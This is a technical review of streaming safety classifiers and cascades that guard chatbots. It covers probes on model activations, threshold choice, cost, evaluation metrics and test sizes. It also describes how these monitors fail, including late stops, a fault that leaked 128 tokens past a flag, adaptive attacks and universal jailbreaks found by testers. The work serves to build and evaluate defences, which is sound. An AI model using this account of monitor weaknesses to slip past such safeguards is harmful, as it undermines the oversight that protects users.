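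$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{the second classifier's} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the first stage's score. Skipping the second classifier when *s* exceeds the upper threshold saves money on obvious attacks and prevents the second classifier from wrongly clearing them. But nothing can then correct a confident false alarm from the first stage. When harm is rare, few cases exceed the upper threshold, so it saves little money and mainly affects errors.

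The first classifier is least accurate on cases between the thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents ResponseGuard, a monitor for text and images. ResponseGuard had an error rate of 17.2% across all cases. When it referred the half it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%. Its error rate on the referred half must therefore have been about 29%. Referring half of all cases would be far too expensive for a large chatbot, but the same principle applies to a much narrower band.

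### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The first stage was an internal model that cost about a third as much as the second, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the second stage's threshold using the 0.1% budget on WildChat. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, since a false alarm there only uses computing time. About 10% of traffic then reached the second stage.

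At these rates, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total cost, so escalating less would have saved little. The final system therefore replaced it with a linear probe on the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange as the model generates the reply. When its score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

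$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's score therefore still affects the verdict after escalation. If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the result is −0.6, and the exchange passes at a threshold of 0. If the probe's logit is 6 and the classifier's is still −5, the result is 1.05, and the system refuses. The weights suit only this pair of classifiers, because another probe that produced logits twice as large for the same exchanges would have twice the effect on the result.

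In the month-long trial on live traffic that gave the 0.05% refusal rate, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared roughly 109 of every 110 it received. Refusing everything the probe flagged at that threshold would have raised the refusal rate to about 5.5%.

The table compares the four systems in the paper. Cost is relative to the oldest system, and the vulnerabilities are the high-risk ones that outside testers found.

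| System | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost formula predicts the eightfold saving over the earlier cascade. If a run of the Haiku classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the earlier cascade takes 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange and the new one takes about 0.055, since the probe uses almost none.

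The evidence for better robustness is weaker. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but only because testers found one rather than the expected two. If it were only as robust as the earlier cascade, and queries were independent, a result at least this favourable would still have about an even chance of occurring. The safest conclusion is that the final system is about as robust as the earlier cascade and uses an eighth of the compute.

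Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for an earlier system. The cascade doesn't account for most of that difference, because the older design in the table already refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the earlier cascade.

### The Gemini cascade

The Google DeepMind researchers combined their probes with prompted Gemini models, using two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and the rest go to Gemini. To find the best pairs of thresholds, the researchers started by sending every prompt to Gemini, then repeatedly moved whichever threshold added the least error per call saved. This gives the lowest error available for each number of Gemini calls.

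An operator can achieve an average cost between those of two threshold pairs by choosing randomly between the pairs for each prompt. The researchers prove that achieving the lowest possible error never requires this randomness. They also warn that it could help attackers, who can resubmit a request until the random choice lets it through.

The cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. As the probe deferred more prompts, the error fell further and then rose again, because Flash misclassified some prompts that the probe got right. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free. The paper is inconsistent about how much traffic the best cascade deferred, giving 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

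All these comparisons are uncertain. At most costs, the 95% confidence intervals of the different cascades overlap. The intervals for probes cover the variation between random starting points in training but not the limited size of the test set, so they understate the real uncertainty. The researchers also drew the curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes the best points on each curve look better than they should. The large cost saving is credible because the probe costs so little, but the claim that a cascade makes fewer errors than Flash alone needs a larger test.

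### Misses in the first stage and errors that differ

The second stage only receives cases that the first stage flags, so a cascade's true positive rate can't exceed that of its first stage. In a streaming system, the probe scores the reply at every token, so until the reply ends it can still flag an attack it missed earlier.

Suppose the first stage catches 95% of attacks and escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges, while the second would catch 90% of attacks and flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges on its own. If an exchange needs a flag from both, the effect depends on how often their errors coincide:

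| | Errors coincide as much as possible | Errors independent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90% | 85.5% |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 0.1% | 0.0055% |

If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the cascade reduces false alarms by a factor of 18 but loses only 4.5 percentage points of detection. The operator can then lower the second classifier's threshold until false alarms are back at 0.1%, which may recover more attacks than the first stage lost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give this as the likely reason some of their cascades slightly outperformed the stronger classifier alone. They caution that the gain on a fixed test set may disappear when attackers look for prompts that the weaker first stage reliably misses.

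Averaging the scores also improves detection when the classifiers make different errors. If the second classifier scores an attack too low, a high score from the probe can still lead to a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues ranked attempted attacks by each classifier's score and found that the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than a smaller language model's did. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging the two language models, although the probe takes much less compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which makes the results slightly optimistic, but equal weights worked almost as well.

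This is probably because the two language models learned by reading similar text and so make similar mistakes, whereas the probe uses the guarded model's own activations. A developer choosing a second stage should therefore check which cases each candidate gets wrong, as well as its overall accuracy.

### PGuard's many thresholds

Alibaba's PGuard also reads the guarded model's activations, but it sorts harm into 29 categories, from drug crimes to unlicensed legal advice. Each category has separate thresholds for requests and replies, and for text and images, so each version that handles both text and images has 116 thresholds. In one version, the threshold for drug crimes is 35% for text requests, 10% for requests with images and 96% for text replies. A score of 50% would therefore block a request but not a text reply.

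Separate thresholds let an operator be stricter about some harms than others. But PGuard flags a position if any category exceeds its threshold, so false alarms add up across categories. If each of the 29 categories were allowed to flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the monitor could flag up to 1.45% of them. The operator therefore has to set one false-alarm limit for the whole monitor and measure the rate with all the categories switched on. Many of the image thresholds are exactly 10%, probably the lowest value the developers' search allowed, so the best values may be lower.

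PGuard's developers tested scoring only every tenth token. Two of its three versions keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token, so the skipped tokens still influence the next score. Scoring at intervals delays a flag by at most nine tokens if the score stays high. In the version that uses exponential moving averages for its summary, more than 95% of flagged texts had at least 20 consecutive tokens scoring above 50%, and any such run includes a scoring point. The version without a summary had less stable scores, so scoring it at intervals is riskier. Fewer scores also mean fewer chances of a false alarm, so the operator should set the thresholds using the deployed system's scoring interval.

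PGuard scores every token. Of the unsafe replies it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. These figures leave out the unsafe replies it missed and don't show whether the harm had already begun when it flagged a reply. *NExT-Guard* compared the timing of flags from two other streaming monitors, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, with the first unsafe token that people marked in each of 300 replies. Both monitors tended to flag replies before that token, which the paper attributes to the monitors reacting to keywords. As with AERIC, early flags may also come from recognising a suspicious request.

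Early stopping also depends on the threshold. ResponseGuard has one threshold for stopping harmful replies early and a stricter one for uses that tolerate few false alarms. An operator who uses the stricter threshold can't expect the same early stopping.

PGuard can also serve as the first stage of a cascade. In one test, it passed flagged cases to YuFeng-XGuard, a separate language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This raised the average F1 score on a set of attacks from 95.16% to 96.72%. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, because the second stage sees only flagged cases and can't add detections. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 62 harmful cases in which false alarms fell from three to one.

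In a more informative test on Alpaca, PGuard flagged 0.215% of the replies, or about 61, and the second stage, YuFeng-XGuard, also flagged 16 of those. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.144% of all replies when used alone, so if the two monitors' errors were independent, it would have flagged almost none of the 61. Some of the 16 may have been harmful. If they weren't, the two monitors share many of their mistakes, and the cascade removes far fewer false alarms than their separate error rates suggest.

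## Testing the monitor on the unit it acts on

An operator choosing a threshold needs error rates measured on the unit the monitor acts on. A monitor can have high accuracy on tokens, or score well on finished texts, and still perform poorly on that unit.

Suppose two monitors each score 1,000 harmless conversations of 10 exchanges, with 200 tokens in every reply. A single token scoring above the threshold flags both the exchange and the conversation that contain it. Monitor 1 reacts to technical terms and wrongly flags two tokens in every reply of 20 conversations about toxicology. Monitor 2 wrongly flags 20 consecutive tokens in one reply in each of 100 conversations on varied subjects.

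| Harmless units wrongly flagged | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (2,000,000) | 400 (0.02%) | 2,000 (0.1%) | Monitor 1 |
| Exchanges (10,000) | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) | Monitor 2 |
| Conversations (1,000) | 20 (2%) | 100 (10%) | Monitor 1 |

If both monitors detect harm equally well, Monitor 2 is better for refusing exchanges and Monitor 1 is better for choosing which conversations people review. Monitor 2 classifies 99.9% of harmless tokens correctly, but it would send one in ten harmless conversations to a reviewer.

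Scores on finished texts can similarly mislead about streaming use. On the test set of Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and WildGuard-7B had almost the same F1 score on complete replies (95.8% and 95.4%). In streaming use, GPT-5.5 flagged 7% of the safe replies at some point, while WildGuard-7B flagged 45%. WildGuard-7B also flagged more of the unsafe replies by the end of the first sentence (48% against 19%). On Safe-RLHF, an outside dataset, however, GPT-5.5 flagged slightly more safe replies than WildGuard-7B (29% against 26%).

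### Detection at a low false positive rate

A detection rate means little without the matching false positive rate. Sharma and colleagues opened a prototype to outside testers, and it withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks without a complete break, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. They had deliberately put robustness first, and their later version refused far less.

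AUROC, the ranking measure in many of the earlier comparisons, summarises detection over all possible thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate *f*:

$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 \text{TPR}(f)\,df$$

The area under the ROC curve weights every false positive rate equally, so half of the area comes from thresholds that flag more than half of all harmless texts. A chatbot has to refuse less than 1% of harmless texts, and that range contributes at most 0.01 to the area.

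For example, suppose one monitor catches no attacks at false positive rates below 1% and all attacks at higher rates, which gives it an AUROC of 0.99. Another catches 90% of attacks at any false positive rate up to 50% and all attacks above that, for an AUROC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first monitor catches no attacks and the second catches 90%, even though the first has the higher AUROC.

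The log-space version gives more weight to low rates:

$$A_{\log}=\frac{1}{\ln(b/a)}\int_a^b \frac{\text{TPR}(f)}{f}\,df$$

With the usual limits of *a* = 0.1% and *b* = 10%, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The two monitors in the example score 50% and 90%, which ranks them correctly for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

Results from He and colleagues show how much the choice between AUROC and log-space AUROC matters. On biology with Llama-3.1-8B, their probe beat the SWiM probe by only 0.8 points in AUROC (98.2% against 97.4%), but by 16.8 points in log-space AUROC (82.2% against 65.4%). On the general high-stakes texts, their probe had the highest AUROC with all three models, by 0.17 to 0.28 points, but the attention-weighted probe had a higher log-space AUROC with all three.

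Evaluators can also report the true positive rate at one fixed false positive rate. Operators need this number, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered it too noisy for comparing classifiers, because a few high-scoring harmless texts determine the threshold. They preferred the log-space measure and averaged it over three orderings of the training data.

That measure still covers false positive rates that many operators would never use. Half of it comes from rates between 1% and 10%, and it excludes rates below 0.1%, although Anthropic's production system refuses only about 0.05% of queries. If a monitor refuses requests by itself, the developer should report its detection rate at the planned false positive rate, with a confidence interval. Rates between 1% and 10% are more relevant to the first stage of a cascade, which may escalate 5% of traffic.

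### How many harmless conversations a test needs

Measuring a rate as low as 0.05% takes a large sample. If a monitor flags none of *n* independent harmless conversations, the highest false positive rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence follows from:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 6,000 conversations, *p* is 0.05%. A perfect result on 6,000 harmless conversations therefore shows only that the rate is unlikely to be above 0.05%. A developer also can't count on a perfect result. Even a monitor with a true rate of 0.01% has a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 6,000 conversations, and the test then has to be larger:

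| False alarms in the test | Harmless conversations needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 33,900 |

Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more data than setting an upper limit on it. A developer needs about 96 false alarms, or about 192,000 conversations, to estimate a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth of its value. The developer needs about 47,000 conversations per monitor to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a rate of 0.05% and one of 0.1%.

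These figures assume independent conversations. If each user contributes *m* conversations, and flags on the same user's conversations have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If each user contributes 20 conversations, and conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, then 6,000 conversations provide about as much information as 2,070 independent ones. Even a test with no false alarms can only bound the false-alarm rate at about 0.14%.

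Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38% increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals. If we treat these as a count of independent events, the true increase could be anywhere from 0.23% to 0.59%. The sample was large enough to show that the increase was in the tenths of a percent, but too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.05%, since even zero extra refusals would have left 0.06% plausible.

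### How much text the user sees

For harmful replies, a test has to measure when the monitor acts as well as whether it does. Suppose the first 120 tokens of a reply are harmless and the rest are harmful. The monitor flags token 151, 30 tokens after the first harmful one, but the software takes a moment to stop, so the user receives 160 tokens, 40 of them harmful. If a second reply is harmful from the first token and the user receives 40 tokens, the user sees the same amount of harmful text in a reply a quarter as long.

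A stopping point given as a share of the reply, such as the 18% average for the Streaming Content Monitor or PGuard's flags within the first 10%, doesn't show how close the flag came to the start of the harm. A token count from the beginning of the reply doesn't show this either. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming monitor detects unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases when the output includes the model's reasoning. A flag at token 128 is very late if the harm starts at token 5. If the harm starts at token 300, the monitor either predicted it or raised a false alarm that happened to come before real harm.

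Average delays can also favour a monitor that misses more. Suppose one monitor catches 50 of 100 harmful replies, each 5 tokens after the harm begins. Another catches the same 50 just as quickly, and 40 more after 50 tokens. The average delay over caught replies is 5 tokens for the first monitor and 25 for the second, although the second is better. A developer should report the misses beside the delays.

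Kavumba and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting results into on-time, late and missed categories. They set the deadline at the end of the first unsafe sentence because their data don't mark the first unsafe token, and an unsafe sentence often begins with neutral words. But a monitor that fires on the sentence's last word counts as on time, even though the user may have read the whole sentence by then.

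*NExT-Guard* compares the distribution of human marks with the distribution of each monitor's flags, and reports that its own monitor matches the human marks best. However, two distributions can match even if the individual flags are wrong. If harm begins 20% of the way through one reply and 80% of the way through another, a monitor that flags the first at 80% and the second at 20% has exactly the right distribution. The delay therefore has to be calculated for each reply separately. The unsafe passage was also easy to locate in the 300 marked replies, so timing may be worse on ambiguous ones.

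How much harmful text the user sees also depends on how the system delivers it. Yu and colleagues hold each sentence in a buffer while the monitor checks it and the model writes the next one. If the monitor flags the first harmful sentence, the user sees none of it, whereas the user would see the whole sentence if the same classifier ran without a buffer. Their monitor flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, but how much harm a user would see depends on whether the flag came by the first harmful sentence or after it.

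### Stops that come too late

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues tested whether their monitor stopped replies early enough. The system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons, with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They sampled 10,000 complete replies to automated jailbreak attempts, and the system blocked 96.70% of the attempts. When only the output classifier blocked an attempt, they cut the reply at the token where the classifier's score first exceeded the threshold. A language model then compared each shortened reply with what an unguarded model would have answered, and judged 117 of the shortened replies harmful.

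The published figure of 1.17% is 117 late stops divided by all 10,000 attempts. The input classifier blocked many of those attempts before they reached the output classifier, so they could not produce a late stop. The appendix doesn't give the number of replies that the output classifier stopped. If it stopped 5,000, 2.3% of the stops came too late, and if it stopped 1,000, 11.7% did. The 1.17% is a fair estimate of how often an attempt succeeded through a late stop, but it doesn't measure how promptly the output classifier stops replies.

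The system failed to block 3.30% of attempts. Including late stops, up to 4.47% of attempts may have produced harmful text, about a third more than the unblocked attempts alone. All the attempts concerned only ten underlying questions, so both figures are less certain than they would normally be with a sample of 10,000.

The test assumed that the text stops at the flagged token. In the earlier bounty programme, however, a software fault let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after a correct flag. Replies in a sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged 607 tokens, so 128 tokens is about a fifth of an average reply.

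Testing the classifier's scores could not have revealed this fault, because the scores were right. The truncation test would also have missed it, because it cut the stored text at the flag. To find such faults, a developer has to record the last token that reaches the user's device and compare its position with the flag's. Human testers find them without looking for them, because they submit the text they received.

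Some evaluations make the opposite error and credit the monitor for flags raised after the harmful content was shown. Cunningham and colleagues counted any flag during the reply as a block, and they note that this may underestimate the attack success rate. Under this rule, a monitor that flagged every harmful reply only at its last token would get a perfect score without protecting anyone.

The effect could be large when the success rate is low. The best probe in their experiments had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. If another 1.17% of attacks had delivered harmful text before the flag, as in the older system's truncation test, the true rate would be about 2.6%. The two systems differ, so this only illustrates how large the error could be. A better test cuts each reply where the user would have stopped receiving it and grades the remaining text by the same standard as an unblocked reply.

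### A list of tests

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Run the deployed rule, threshold and stopping code on stored traffic, and record what the user receives | Harmless replies cut off partway through, or text delivered after a flag |
| Use inputs and replies as short and as long as those in live traffic | Harm diluted in long texts, false alarms that increase with length, or very short harmful replies that can't trigger the rule |
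| Train the classifier from several random seeds | An improvement that came from one lucky training run |
| Score harmless texts from experts in the monitored subjects | A monitor that detects the subject instead of the harm |
| Score conversations with harm spread over several turns, and harmless ones on the same topics | Harm that no single exchange reveals, or a total that rises in any long discussion of a sensitive subject |
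| Let testers adapt their attacks to the finished monitor | Weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks doesn't contain |

A single average over all these tests would hide the failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports nine separate error rates, four of them on kinds of data not used to train the probes or choose thresholds. The separate rates revealed that some probes did well on short prompts but missed nearly every long attack.

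Judging a training method requires runs with several seeds. In the chemistry tests by He and colleagues, the variance penalty gained 0.7 points with Llama, but the standard deviation between runs was more than 2.5 points. An operator who deploys one probe needs that probe's error rates, regardless of how probes trained with other seeds would perform. Variation between seeds also doesn't capture the uncertainty from a small test set. In the timing test by Kavumba and colleagues, the share of flags on time varied by only 0.2 points between seeds, but with only 813 replies, the margin of error is about 1.8 points either way.

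The choice of harmless expert texts can decide the result. He and colleagues used the same attacks throughout their chemistry tests, but their probe's log-space AUROC with Llama was 99.9% when the harmless texts were science exam questions, 87.6% when they were random chatbot conversations outside chemistry, and 68.0% when they were real users' chemistry questions. A developer who tested only on exam questions would conclude that the monitor hardly ever confuses chemistry with weapons. He and colleagues also found that their method still performs worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, which short test questions can't show.

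Adaptive testing is the hardest kind of testing to replace with stored data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reused attacks from testers who were attacking other systems and did not know about the probes. The researchers warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. The Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

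Even a long bounty programme shows only the minimum that attackers can do. Cunningham and colleagues found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions among the 569,000 queries that outside testers sent to the cascade of two language models. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks (methods that work on nearly all forbidden questions) for the same system, but finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.
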